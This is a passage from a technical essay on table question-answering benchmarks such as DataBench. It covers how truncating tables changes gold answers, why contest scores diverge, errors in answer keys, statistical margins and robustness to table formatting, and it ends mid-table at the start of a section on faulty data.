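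A buyer can take a score as evidence about a product only if the supplier tested the product as sold. TeleAI's 95.02% does not show how well Mistral-Large will do in someone else's software, or how well TableReasoner will do without the fine-tuning and the voting. The buyer should also ask how long an answer takes and what it costs. They should ask what happens when the system fails, because nearly all the errors that remain after repair look like ordinary answers.

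For a model developer, the useful comparison keeps the system fixed and changes the model, as the code-generation column in the first table does. But one such comparison isn't enough to rank models, because the order can change with the system. Qwen2.5-72B scores higher than Qwen2.5-32B with plain code but lower inside TableReasoner.

To test a new method, researchers need to compare several systems on one model, but published results often change both the system and the model. *MoCA-Agent* (2026) reports 81.40% on WikiTableQuestions with Qwen3.6-27B and credits its method for the improvement. One of the earlier systems in its comparison, TIDE-Agent, scored 75.00% with GPT-3.5, a model several years older. The six-point gain could come from the method, the newer model or both, and running both methods on the same model would show which.

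## Full tables and twenty-row tables

GPT-4o answered 77 more contest questions correctly when it read tables of at most twenty rows than when it read the full tables. When it wrote code instead, it answered nine fewer correctly with the short tables. Osés Grijalba and colleagues ranked the two settings separately and suggested that the short tables might be easier for current models because a whole table fits into a prompt.

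It is natural to expect twenty-row tables to be easier than full ones, but this assumes that the system reads the rows at all, that the model makes good use of whatever is in its prompt, and that removing most of the rows doesn't change the question. If those assumptions hold, a shorter table helps because no rows are missing from the prompt and the model has less to count.

### Which twenty rows

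In the row-limited setting, the researchers cut each table to twenty rows and recompute the gold answer from those rows. The wording of the question stays the same, and the table's columns are supposed to stay the same too. The cut removes half of the bookshop's inventory but 99.99% of the World Bank contracts.

Descriptions of the short tables differ on which rows they keep. In 2024, Osés Grijalba and colleagues wrote that the short version has the first twenty rows. In their contest overview, they call the short tables "sampled versions", and the dataset's description on Hugging Face refers only to a sample of twenty rows.

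The gold answers show that the short Forbes table is not the first twenty rows of the full table, although the paper's definition implies that it is. The copy of the full table on Hugging Face runs from the richest person down, and its first twenty rows include Elon Musk, seven technology billionaires and two women. An early version of the answer key, published by the research group Cardiff NLP, gives the number of technology billionaires in the short table as 0. The richest person in the short table made their money in food and drink and ranks 288th, and the list of women's ranks is empty. The twenty rows look like a random draw from the whole list.

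The same early version of the short Forbes table had only 11 of the 17 columns and left out the names and biographies. The files have changed since then. According to the Hugging Face history, the organisers regenerated at least one other short table, of New York Airbnb listings, while fixing bugs. They may also have cut the contest tables differently. Anyone comparing row-limited scores from different papers should check that the teams used the same files.

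One advantage of random rows is that they give less help to a model that has memorised only the opening rows of a public table.

### How a cut changes the answers

Cardiff NLP's early answer key gives two gold answers, one for the full table and one for the twenty-row version, to each of 60 questions about three tables: the Forbes list, the Titanic passengers and a survey about people's love lives. Only 25 of the 60 questions have the same answer for both versions, even ignoring the order of items in lists.

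| Answer type | Questions | Same answer | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 13 | 9 | Did any Titanic passenger pay more than $500? True becomes false |
| Category | 13 | 8 | The richest person's industry changes from cars to food and drink |
| Number | 13 | 2 | Passengers without siblings or spouses aboard fall from 604 to 12 |
| List of categories | 12 | 6 | Brazil replaces India among the top three countries for billionaires |
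| List of numbers | 9 | 0 | The two largest car fortunes become an empty list |

An answer can also differ between the full and short tables because of an error. The full-table answer for the three oldest ages among the Titanic's survivors is 24, 22 and 27, but the short table includes a survivor aged 56. Since the short table is part of the full one, the full-table answer must be wrong.

Seven of the 25 Forbes questions have zero or an empty list as their new answer, as one would expect from a small sample. If a share *p* of the rows meets a condition, the probability that a random sample of twenty contains no matching row is about (1 − *p*)²⁰. This is 36% when *p* is 5% and 82% when *p* is 1%. With no matching rows, a model may only need to return an empty list for a question that originally required it to filter, sort and pick the top six values.

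Other questions become harder to answer fairly. One asks for the five most common sources of billionaires' wealth. The answer for the full table starts with real estate and investments, while the answer for the twenty-row table includes WeWork and semiconductor materials. Those two almost certainly account for one person each, so the order of the rows probably determined which of the many tied sources were included.

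A category can also be missing from the short table. The three least common hair lengths in the full love survey are medium, long and bald, but in the short table they are short, medium and long, presumably because none of the twenty people is bald. It is then unclear whether "bald" should count as the least common length, with zero people, an ambiguity that doesn't arise with the full table.

An invented passenger list shows how these problems combine. Someone asks which ticket class had the fewest survivors:

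| Class | Passengers, full table | Survivors, full table | Passengers, cut table | Survivors, cut table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 120 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 180 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 500 | 110 | 11 | 3 |

A model might write `df[df["Survived"]]["Class"].value_counts().idxmin()`, which counts the survivors in each class and returns the class with the fewest. On the full table, it correctly returns "second". On the cut table, the filter removes every second-class passenger, so second class is missing from the counts. First and third are tied, and the program returns one of them, although the right answer is still "second".

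A slightly different program, `df.groupby("Class")["Survived"].sum().idxmin()`, keeps all the passengers and adds up the survivors in each class. It returns the right answer on both tables. But if the sample had contained no second-class passengers, this program would also have returned "first", and it isn't obvious what the gold answer should be in that case.

A short table can therefore expose a faulty program that happens to work on the full one. It can also hide faults. If a numeric column contains a few stray codes, twenty random rows may well include none of them, and a program that would crash on the full table will run.

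### Reading gets easier, up to a point

Xiong and colleagues tested nine models on both versions of the contest tables, with these results:

| Model | Reading, full | Reading, twenty rows | Code, full | Code, twenty rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.24% | 27.78% | 69.15% | 69.92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.12% | 48.85% | 77.39% | 77.59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32.37% | 41.95% | 81.03% | 81.03% |
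| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.95% | 51.92% | 81.03% | 81.22% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.31% | 25.10% | 51.15% | 51.72% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 35.82% | 42.34% | 74.14% | 77.39% |
| TeleChat2-35B | 32.18% | 42.72% | 71.07% | 78.54% |
| Mistral-Large | 34.48% | 48.85% | 85.63% | 83.91% |
| GPT-4o | 41.57% | 56.32% | 85.44% | 83.72% |

When the models read the table in the prompt, eight of the nine scored between 6.5 and 14.8 points higher on the twenty-row tables than on the full ones. Only the small Llama model did worse.

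GPT-4o's gain varied greatly by answer type. It got 42 number questions right on the full tables and 82 on the short ones, and this increase of 40 was about half of its total improvement. Its score on the type labelled "category" (possibly the lists of numbers) rose from 28.57% to 59.34%. It got 109 boolean questions right on the full tables and 108 on the short ones.

Truncation probably explains much of this pattern, because the models were answering from only part of the largest tables. A count based on part of a table is nearly always too low, but a true-or-false answer often stays the same, as nine of the 13 did in the early answer key. The effect of truncation also depends on how the file is sorted. For example, the top of the Forbes list is enough to find the richest person in the world but not to count the women on it.

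The team also divided the 15 contest tables into three groups of five by number of cells. The small tables average 2,882 cells, the medium ones 18,131 and the large ones about 1.5 million. Accuracy for reading fell sharply from each group to the next larger one, while accuracy for code stayed fairly stable. Each group has its own questions, so size may not be the only cause of the decline, but it's hard to think of another cause that would affect reading so much more than code.

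Even with the whole table in the prompt, GPT-4o got 44% of the questions wrong on tables with at most twenty rows, compared with 16% when it used code. Most people could answer many of these questions by scanning a column.

The prompt made the task harder than necessary because it required the model to answer first and explain briefly afterwards, with no chance to write out any working beforehand. Xiong and colleagues mention the lack of explicit reasoning as a weakness of the method. A current model that works through the rows before answering would probably do much better, so 56.32% is a poor guide to how well models can read a short table today.

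A twenty-row table can still be large. The supermarket catalogue has 204 columns, so its short version has up to 4,080 cells. That is more cells than there are in the full versions of three other contest tables: the bookshop's inventory, the cost-of-living index and the mortality data.

### Code hardly notices the difference

With code, the nine models gained an average of one point on the short tables, compared with nine points for reading. Six models did better on the short tables, two did worse and one scored the same. TeleChat2-35B, TeleAI's own model, gained 7.5 points, which accounts for most of the average.

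A program is as long for twenty rows as for a million, and a table schema grows with the number of columns, not rows. Cutting rows therefore hardly changes what the model reads or writes in a system that uses a schema.

Xiong and colleagues' plain code prompts presented the table as text instead, so a long table could still fill the prompt with rows. This may be why TeleChat2-35B did so much worse on the full tables. Replacing TableReasoner's schema with text lowered its score by 5.37 points on full tables but only 1.92 on short ones, probably because the text of twenty rows already contains nearly everything the schema would summarise.

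Site and colleagues, who also gave their models a schema, found that the short tables were usually harder. They tested four models on the development and contest questions, and in seven of the eight comparisons the model scored higher on the full tables. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest gap on the contest questions, scoring 84.67% on the full tables and 80.84% on the short ones, a difference of 20 questions. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which scored about a point higher on the short contest tables.

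One possible cause is that the team built every schema from the full table and also used it for the short version. The model might then read that a column has 40 different values, including "Technology", when the twenty rows contain only six, none of them "Technology". A program that takes the first matching row, for instance, will crash if no row matches. The team didn't test a schema built from the short tables, so this remains a guess. New ties and empty results could have lowered the scores even with an accurate schema.

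The contest's winning entry, TableReasoner, scored 95.02% on full tables and 92.91% on short ones. Before fine-tuning, its best version answered only three more questions correctly on the full tables than on the short ones. Fine-tuning widened the gap to seven questions, and majority voting widened it to 11, the same gap as in the official scores. The team had fine-tuned its models only on full-table examples, so the gap probably comes more from the training than from a difference in difficulty between the two settings.

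### What the contest averages hide

Across all submissions, average accuracy was 55.43% on the full tables and 53.82% on the short ones, according to Osés Grijalba and colleagues. It would be easy to conclude that cutting the tables made the task slightly harder. But some teams' two scores are so far apart that they can't both reflect the same working system. In the final ranking, 11 of the 52 entries have a gap of more than ten points:

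| Entry | Full tables | Twenty rows |
|---|---|---|
| Core Intelligence - Accuris | 87.16% | 9.77% |
| grazh | 83.72% | 36.78% |
| Exploration Lab IITK | 79.69% | 58.81% |
| MRT | 70.50% | 33.91% |
| serrz | 58.05% | 30.90% |
| tabaqa_team | 54.79% | 84.87% |
| AlphaPro | 38.46% | 53.85% |
| TSOTSA | 37.74% | 62.26% |
| CAILMD-24 | 36.40% | 67.43% |
| Laughter | 10.54% | 30.00% |
| SUT | 3.70% | 34.38% |

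Some of the six entries that did better on short tables may have read the tables in their prompts, which would produce this pattern. But all six gained more than 14.8 points, the largest gain that Xiong and colleagues measured for a system that works this way, and only AlphaPro, at 15.4 points, was close to that figure. The other five may have used programs that ran out of time or memory on the large tables, or their submissions may have been incomplete.

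The five entries that did much worse on short tables are harder to explain by method, because neither reading a table nor running code on it should lose 20 points or more when the table shrinks. Some teams may have submitted their full-table answers for both settings. Teams could enter either setting or both, and the contest website scored the two together. *MRT at SemEval-2025 Task 8* reports a result only for full tables and doesn't mention the short-table setting, where the ranking lists the team at 33.91%.

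The early answer key allows a rough estimate of how much such a mistake would lower a score. If the contest answers of each type stayed the same on the short tables as often as those 60 answers did, a perfect set of full-table answers would score about 37% on the short tables. The scores of grazh, MRT and serrz, between 31% and 37%, are near that figure. This evidence is only circumstantial, since the rates come from three other tables. The teams' answer files would show whether they made the mistake. It also can't explain the 9.77% scored by Core Intelligence - Accuris, which is too low even for answers from the wrong tables and looks more like the result of a misaligned file.

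Leaving out these 11 entries gives a fairer comparison:

| Entries | Average, full tables | Average, twenty rows |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 in the ranking | 65.96% | 64.71% |
| The 41 with a gap under ten points | 69.98% | 69.80% |
| The 39 with a gap under five points | 71.14% | 70.98% |

Among the 41, the median difference is less than one question out of 522. Nineteen of them did better on the full tables and 22 on the short ones. The ten-point limit is arbitrary, but across all 52 entries the median difference is still only two questions, in favour of the short tables. (These figures pair the three entries of one team, langtechdata61, in order of their scores.) So for the typical contest system, it made no real difference whether a table had twenty rows or 200,000.

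Eight of the ten best full-table entries with comparable scores did better on the full tables than on the twenty-row tables, a small pattern that is not visible in the average. Some of these teams may have developed their systems mainly on full tables, as the winners did.

### Varying the length alone

The contest's full-table and twenty-row settings differ in both table length and answers, because cutting the tables changes some answers and introduces new ties and empty results. A gap between the two scores could come from either difference or both, and equal scores may hide effects that cancel out. To measure the effect of length, a researcher has to keep the answer fixed while the table grows.

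Padding would do this for many questions. If the question is how many first-class passengers paid more than 50, the researcher can start with twenty rows and add third-class passengers until there are 200, 2,000 or 20,000. The answer and the program that finds it stay the same, but a reader has to pick the same few rows out of a larger table. Moving those rows from the top to the middle or the end would also show whether their position matters.

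Padding doesn't work for an average over a whole column, because every row affects the answer. The researcher could instead repeat the entire table *k* times, which leaves averages, medians, maximums and percentages unchanged and multiplies counts and sums by *k*. But the duplicates would make the table look odd and create ties in a question about the top three fares.

It would take less work to use the existing contest data and compare scores only on questions with the same gold answer in both settings, but this would favour the questions least affected by truncation. In the early answer key, 17 of the 25 unchanged answers are booleans or categories. A model that read only a fragment of a large table would often get these right, so the effect of length would look smaller than it is.

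Published tests on long tables don't go this far, but they do compare short and long tables without recomputing any answers. WTQ-L is a collection of longer tables, with widely varying numbers of rows, derived from WikiTableQuestions. *TableRoute* reports results on both collections for a system that can read the whole table, reduce it to the relevant part first, or run a program. The researchers also forced the system to use one method throughout. These are averages over GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B:

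| Method | WikiTableQuestions, mostly short | WTQ-L, mostly long | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole table | 75.2% | 41.0% | 34.2 points |
| Reducing the table first | 73.8% | 61.3% | 12.5 points |
| Running a program | 64.6% | 59.5% | 5.1 points |
| Choosing a method for each question | 78.8% | 67.6% | 11.2 points |

As in the contest, long tables lowered scores far more for reading than for code. On the short Wikipedia tables, reading beat running a program by more than ten points, but on DataBench's short tables, GPT-4o scored 27 points lower by reading than by writing code. The prompts and questions also differed. Wikipedia cells often need interpretation, which is better suited to reading, while DataBench questions mostly involve counts, filters and rankings.

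The effect of length also depends on what the model must do with the rows. In a separate analysis, *TableRoute* groups questions by table size, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Reading accuracy was 76.3% for tables of up to 2,048 tokens and 63.9% for those above 6,144. It fell from 74.7% to 44.9% on questions that required totals, counts or other aggregates, but only from 76.3% to 69.1% on questions about a neighbouring row, such as which event came next.

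All these tables fitted into the models' prompts, so the models could have trouble with a table long before it was too big to fit. For each model, *TableRoute* estimates the largest table size up to which accuracy stays reliably within ten points of the model's accuracy on small tables. For Llama3.3-70B, the limit was 4,352 tokens for lookups and 3,328 for sorting, counting and calculating. At two tokens per cell, the twenty-row version of the supermarket catalogue would be about twice that long.

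These limits are probably too strict. The researchers grouped the questions by table size and required the lower end of each group's confidence interval, not its accuracy, to stay above the threshold. Llama3.3-70B scored 74% on small tables, so its threshold was 64%. If it also scored 74% on a group of larger tables, with 37 out of 50 questions right, the lower end of the interval would be about 62%, and the group would fail even though accuracy hadn't dropped.

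The tables and questions also differ at each length, so something other than length could explain part of the decline. For example, a long Wikipedia table may list every season of a football club and lead to more counting questions than a short one. The three models are also from 2024, but the newer GPT-5-mini still declined, from 82.5% on WikiTableQuestions to 69.6% on WTQ-L, even with *TableRoute* choosing the method for each question.

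## How far the scores can be trusted: wrong answer keys, small samples and rewording

The contest winners, Xiong and colleagues, matched 496 of the 522 gold answers, or 95.02%. That score measures their system fairly only if the gold answers are right. Anyone who expects a similar score on other tables must also assume that 522 questions are a large enough sample and that the result doesn't depend on how the questions were phrased or the tables arranged.

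### Faults in an answer key

Even with a perfect scorer, a good system can lose points because of the questions and answers themselves. DataBench has examples of three such faults:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gold answer is wrong | An early answer key gives 24, 22 and 27 as the three oldest ages among the Titanic's survivors, but one survivor was 56 | Correct the answer |
| The question has more than one reasonable meaning | Which hair lengths are least common, in a twenty-row table with no bald people? "Bald" could count as zero or not count at all | Rewrite the question |
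| The question is clear, but several answers are right | Which five basketball players played the fewest games, when 26 of them played one? | Accept any valid answer |

The wrong ages may be the most common ones, in which case whoever wrote the gold program counted the ages instead of sorting them.

The hair question is worded ambiguously, so two careful people can interpret it differently. The basketball question is clear, but more than one player is a correct answer. Bujnowski and colleagues, who found the basketball example, list ambiguous wording and multiple correct answers as separate problems in DataBench, along with language mistakes and questions that require converting units.

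Other benchmarks have the same faults. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) gives examples from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. One question asks for the names of certain cards, but the gold query wrongly returns their ID numbers. Another asks which school in Contra Costa has the most test takers, but more than one column could reasonably supply the answer.

Some loose wording is harmless because convention settles the meaning. Gomm and colleagues give the example of "highest mountain", which everyone takes to mean the highest in the world. They recommend measuring accuracy only on questions with a single reading, and using the looser ones to test whether a system chooses a sensible interpretation. DataBench doesn't label its questions this way, so its accuracy figure combines the ability to answer clear questions with the ability to interpret loose ones.

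The column labels also contain mistakes. Osés Grijalba and colleagues leave out the class column for the question about the oldest passenger, and they label the fare column as a category in one sample item and as a number in another. The scorer doesn't use these labels, so the mistakes don't affect the scores, but they suggest that the rest of the annotation needs checking too.

### Evidence from two contest teams

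Nobody appears to have published a full audit of DataBench's answer key. The best evidence comes from teams that ran into problems while building their systems.

Xiong and colleagues kept 1,184 of the 1,308 training and development questions for fine-tuning. The 124 they dropped (9.5%) don't give the answer key's error rate, because they were choosing training material rather than checking the key. Human reviewers looked only at the questions that no model had answered correctly, and removed the ambiguous ones. The models then retried the rest with hints, so some of the 124 may be fair questions that were still too hard.

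A wrong gold answer could also survive this process if one model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it. With at least three models and five runs each, one mistake in 15 runs would be enough to match a wrong true-or-false answer. A hint can lead a model to a wrong gold answer as easily as to a right one. The true error rate could be higher or lower than 9.5%.

The 21 contest questions that none of Bujnowski and colleagues' best models answered correctly make up 4.0% of the test. Some are unfair, and others, such as the one about the suns in a book title, are fair but hard.

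Checking only the questions a model fails also misses some errors in the answer key. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports a check of Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark, that found 183 gold errors among the questions its own model failed and 62, a quarter of the total, among those it passed. In one flight database, stray spaces in the text cells made many gold queries fail, while the model's queries handled the spaces correctly.

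### An audit of two similar benchmarks

The closest thing to an audit of DataBench is a study of two text-to-SQL benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, by Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. Each question in these benchmarks comes with a gold SQL query, and the output of that query is the gold answer. The researchers examined 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public gold queries. They worked in three steps:

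1. An AI reviewer, built on OpenAI's o3 model, ran test queries on the database for up to 30 rounds per question and wrote a report on possible errors.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every question that the reviewer had flagged. If they disagreed, all four discussed it.
3. The researchers looked for the same kinds of mistake in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty questions from an earlier audit by a team called Arcwise.

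The human check was necessary because about one in six of the AI reviewer's flags on BIRD was a false alarm. The reviewer also missed 23 of Arcwise's 161 faulty questions, so the audit may not have found every error.

Jin and colleagues found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions (62.8%). Their shorter paper, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (2026), gives 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow, or 80 questions, but it used the benchmark as it was before the developers clarified some questions in July 2025. The developers updated the gold queries again that October, so the current rate may be lower than either figure.

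| Type of error | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the boundary values, but the query includes them |
| The query misreads the data | 152 | 44 | A query about schools also includes school districts |
| The background knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | A query about grades 1 to 12 uses "K-12" enrolment, which includes kindergarten |
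| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

Some questions have more than one type of error, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

The share of gold answers that are wrong may be below half, because these rates include ambiguous questions and a faulty query can still return the right answer if the data doesn't expose the fault. But even without any of the ambiguous questions, 185 BIRD questions (37%) and 58 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (48%) have a faulty query or faulty background information.

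Both benchmarks had already been carefully checked, so careful checking evidently doesn't guarantee a reliable answer key. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. Spider 2.0 corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of validation and 5% in a second.

### What happened to the rankings

To see whether the errors mattered, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set of 1,534. They found that 48 needed correcting. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. These six moved the most or held the top places:

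| System | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The average system moved five places. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower.

CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81%. On 12 questions, it gained the point after the researchers corrected only the gold query, and in 11 of those cases the query it had written for the original question already matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. OpenSearch-SQL lost the point on six questions after the researchers corrected only the gold query, and in four of them its query had also failed to exclude duplicates. A wrong key therefore favours systems that make the same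 mistakes as the people who wrote it.

The researchers also compared whole rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the original 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably typical. The original ranking's correlation with the ranking on the corrected questions was only 0.32, but this figure is imprecise because it is based on 16 systems. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7, so the original ranking could still be moderately informative.

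Besides changing answers, the researchers reworded 19 questions, corrected the background information for 17, and added data to the database for six so that faulty queries would no longer return the right result. Some systems' scores may have improved because the questions became clearer. The team also revised each question in up to three rounds to reach agreement with the AI reviewer, and this process might favour systems that interpret questions the way o3 does.

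### What this means for DataBench

A person writing one line of pandas can make the same kinds of mistake. They can forget to remove duplicates, include the wrong boundary value, misunderstand a technical term or sort numbers stored as text. One BIRD query sorts lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00", so it can miss the slowest lap.

The error rates in BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow don't apply to DataBench. Those two benchmarks spread their data over several tables, and many of their errors come from combining the tables incorrectly. The gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow average about 162 words and symbols, while a short line of code answers most DataBench questions. DataBench also fixes the form of each answer, which removes some of the ambiguity about what to return.

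The contest scores are evidence against a very high error rate in the answer key. If half of the gold answers were wrong, a system could match 95% of them only by making nearly all the same mistakes. The winning system's answers differ from the key on 26 questions. If the key is faulty on any of the other 496, the system must have made the same mistake, chosen the same reading or broken a tie the same way. This argument is weaker for the original 65 tables, where published scores are generally lower.

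A few corrections to the answer key could still reorder the teams just below the winners, as could a change of scorer, but the winners are too far ahead to be overtaken this way.

Fixing the answer key would take human reviewers as well as software, because an automatic check can miss many bad questions. For *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about tables in telecom standards, language models generated 3,000 questions, and 1,412 passed an automatic check. Eight experts then reviewed those 1,412 and accepted only 817. They required a correct answer, a question that an expert might ask, and exactly one defensible option. People wrote DataBench's questions, so a smaller share would probably fail such a review.

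### How much 522 questions can show

AILS-NTUA took second place by answering one more question correctly than Bujnowski and colleagues, a lead of 0.19 percentage points. A lead that small is almost no evidence of which system would do better on another test.

The usual margin of error for an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a system that scores 95% on 522 questions, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so its long-run accuracy on questions of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 97%.

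But the questions aren't independent, because they share 15 tables. A system that misreads a column in the coffee-shop table may get several questions wrong for the same reason. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of questions per table. The value *ρ* measures how much more alike a system's results are on questions about the same table than on questions about different tables. If *ρ* is 0, sharing a table makes no difference. If it is 1, the system gets everything about a table right or everything wrong, and the 522 questions are worth no more than 15.

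In the contest, *m* is 522/15, or 34.8. If we assume for illustration that *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 33.8 × 0.05, or 2.69. The margin is multiplied by the square root of 2.69 and rises from 1.9 to 3.1 points, and the test is only as informative as 194 independent questions. Anyone with a team's marked answers could estimate the real value of *ρ*, which would differ from system to system.

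| Assumed *ρ* | Margin at 95% accuracy | Margin at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 0.02 | ±2.4 points | ±4.0 points |
| 0.05 | ±3.1 points | ±5.0 points |
| 0.10 | ±3.9 points | ±6.4 points |

Even these margins are slightly too narrow. With only 15 tables, the multiplier should be about 2.14 instead of 1.96, which widens a margin of 3.1 to 3.4. The organisers also chose the tables instead of drawing them at random, and no formula can account for how those tables differ from a particular company's files.

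Adding questions on new tables would reduce the margin more than adding questions on the existing ones. With *ρ* at 0.05, doubling the number of questions on the same 15 tables would reduce the margin from 3.1 to 2.8 points. Putting the extra questions on 15 new tables instead would reduce it to 2.2.

Comparing two systems requires a different calculation because both answered the same questions. Only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong affect the difference between their scores. If there are *d* such questions, one system must lead by more than roughly 1.96 × √*d* questions before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

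The winners got 26 questions wrong and the runner-up 53, so *d* can't be more than 79. At that maximum, the winners would need a lead of more than 17 questions, and they had 27. Allowing for shared tables with the same design effect raises the requirement to 29, but it falls back below 27 if the two systems got at least five of the same questions wrong. That seems very likely, since all of Bujnowski and colleagues' strongest models got the same 21 questions wrong, so the winners' lead is probably real.

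The order below them is much less certain. The nine entries from second to tenth place are within 20 questions of one another. If two of them disagreed on 60 questions, one would need to lead by more than 15 before chance became an unlikely explanation, or by about 25 after allowing for questions that share a table. A buyer choosing among these systems would do better to compare their cost and speed.

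### Shuffling rows and changing the format

The same table can appear in a prompt with commas between the values, as JSON or as HTML, and a person would give the same answer each time. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do too. They took about 100 examples from each of ten table datasets and wrote every table in seven text formats. They also changed the arrangement in four ways, such as shuffling the rows or swapping rows with columns. This produced 35 versions of each example, nearly always with the same correct answer.

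They ran 14 models on all the versions and calculated a robustness score for each. For each example, they subtracted the model's lowest score from its highest, then averaged these gaps and subtracted the average from 1. A perfectly consistent model would get 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.70, followed by GPT-4o at 0.69. Mixtral 8x7B scored lowest at 0.49.

A score of 0.70 means that the average gap between a model's scores on the best and worst versions of an example was 0.30. The measure uses only these two extremes, so the result sounds worse than it is. On a question marked right or wrong, a model that fails one version out of 35 has the same gap as one that fails half of them.

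Average accuracy was steadier. For any one model, changing the text format moved its overall score by at most 0.06, and no format was best across the models. Shuffling and the other rearrangements had no consistent effect.

But a difference of 0.06 can change a ranking when the models are close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 all averaged 0.50, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.48. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that rankings from different single versions often disagreed. On a set of financial questions, agreement (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.35 with one version to 0.93 with 11. Across the datasets, 50 examples in two versions ranked the models about as reliably as 100 examples in one. Adding versions is therefore an easy way to improve a small benchmark, although reformatting the same 15 tables wouldn't show how a system handles a new one.

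Ezzakri and colleagues did find that one format, HTML, worked best for most of the 20 open-weight models they tested on 500 multiple-choice questions about telecom tables. Llama models did slightly better with Markdown, a simpler way of laying out text. Pictures of the tables worked much worse. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can read images, scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with pictures. The results may differ from ToRR's because 28% of the telecom tables have several levels of headings, which HTML can mark explicitly. DataBench's tables have one row of headings, so HTML probably has less of an advantage there.

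*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. In the early stages of processing, models spread their attention more widely over an HTML table than over a Markdown one. So the format changes how a model processes a table, but wider attention isn't necessarily a disadvantage, since most models in *TeleTables* did best with HTML.

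These experiments mostly test models that read the table directly, and ToRR's models are from 2024. In systems that write code, shuffling the rows doesn't change a count or an average, but it can change which of several tied rows comes first and which rows the model sees as examples. Bujnowski and colleagues typically put 20 example rows in their prompts, and adding rows raised accuracy by 8.8 points for pandas code and 5.9 for SQL. They don't report whether a different selection of rows would have worked as well.

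Xiong and colleagues used only Markdown when they compared in-prompt reading with plain code generation, and they acknowledge that another format could have given different results. A change of a few points wouldn't close GPT-4o's 44-point gap between the two methods, but it could reverse the order of Mistral-Large and GPT-4o, which were one question apart when using code.

### Rewording the questions

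Nobody seems to have tested how much scores change when DataBench's questions are reworded. Bujnowski and colleagues came closest when they had Qwen 2.5 write five paraphrases of each question and added them to the prompt. This raised accuracy by 1.9 points with pandas and 1 point with SQL, which suggests that the original wording caused some of the errors. It doesn't show how well the system would do if it were given only a reworded question. The team thinks paraphrases help with ambiguous questions, for example by using the exact column names.

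The wording of the prompt also affects the score, sometimes for no obvious reason. One of the team's prompts repeated the word "executable" by mistake, and it worked better than the corrected version. The team doesn't report the size of the difference, which may have been only a few questions.

A rewording test needs careful checking, because a reworded question can have a different answer. *T²-RAGBench* (2025), a benchmark about documents that combine text and tables, reworded existing questions. It checked 1,583 wrong answers by hand and traced about 6% to faulty rewording and about 5% to original questions that were unclear. In nearly 90% of the faulty rewordings, the question had changed from asking for a value to asking for a percentage.

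The share of questions a system answers correctly in every wording is also a better measure for such a test than average accuracy. Suppose two systems each score 90% on each of three wordings. A system that fails the same questions every time gets 90% of them right in all three wordings, while one that fails different questions each time could get as few as 70% right in all three. The second system is harder to rely on, because an employee who asks a question once can't tell whether their wording is one that works.

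### The highest score worth comparing

If all 21 of the questions that Bujnowski and colleagues' best models got wrong have unfair gold answers, and the rest of the key is sound, a perfect system would score 501 out of 522, or 96.0%, unless it matched some of the unfair answers by luck. That is only five more than the winners' score of 496.

A new system could therefore beat the winners by at most five questions. Even if it answered those five correctly and missed none that the winners got right, the evidence that it was better would be weak. If the two systems were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favour the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Researchers usually want less than 5%, and this calculation doesn't allow for questions that share a table.

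The 96% is a rough guess. Some of the 21 questions are hard but fair, so newer models may answer them, and there may be faults elsewhere in the answer key. Until someone audits the key, it makes sense to treat systems that score above about 95% as tied. A score of 98% or 99% would call for a close look at the additional answers marked correct, which could come from a better system or from one that has learned the key along with its mistakes. If the system gives answers that match the key but contradict the table, it has learned the key.

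## Faulty data and questions that have no answer

Even a corrected answer key would rest on the assumption behind every DataBench item, that the table contains one right answer and the system should return it. A competent analyst sometimes has to do something else. Imagine a clinic's table of 1,000 patients, with columns for date of birth, weight in kilograms and date of last visit:

| Question | Problem | What a careful analyst would do |
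|---|---|---|
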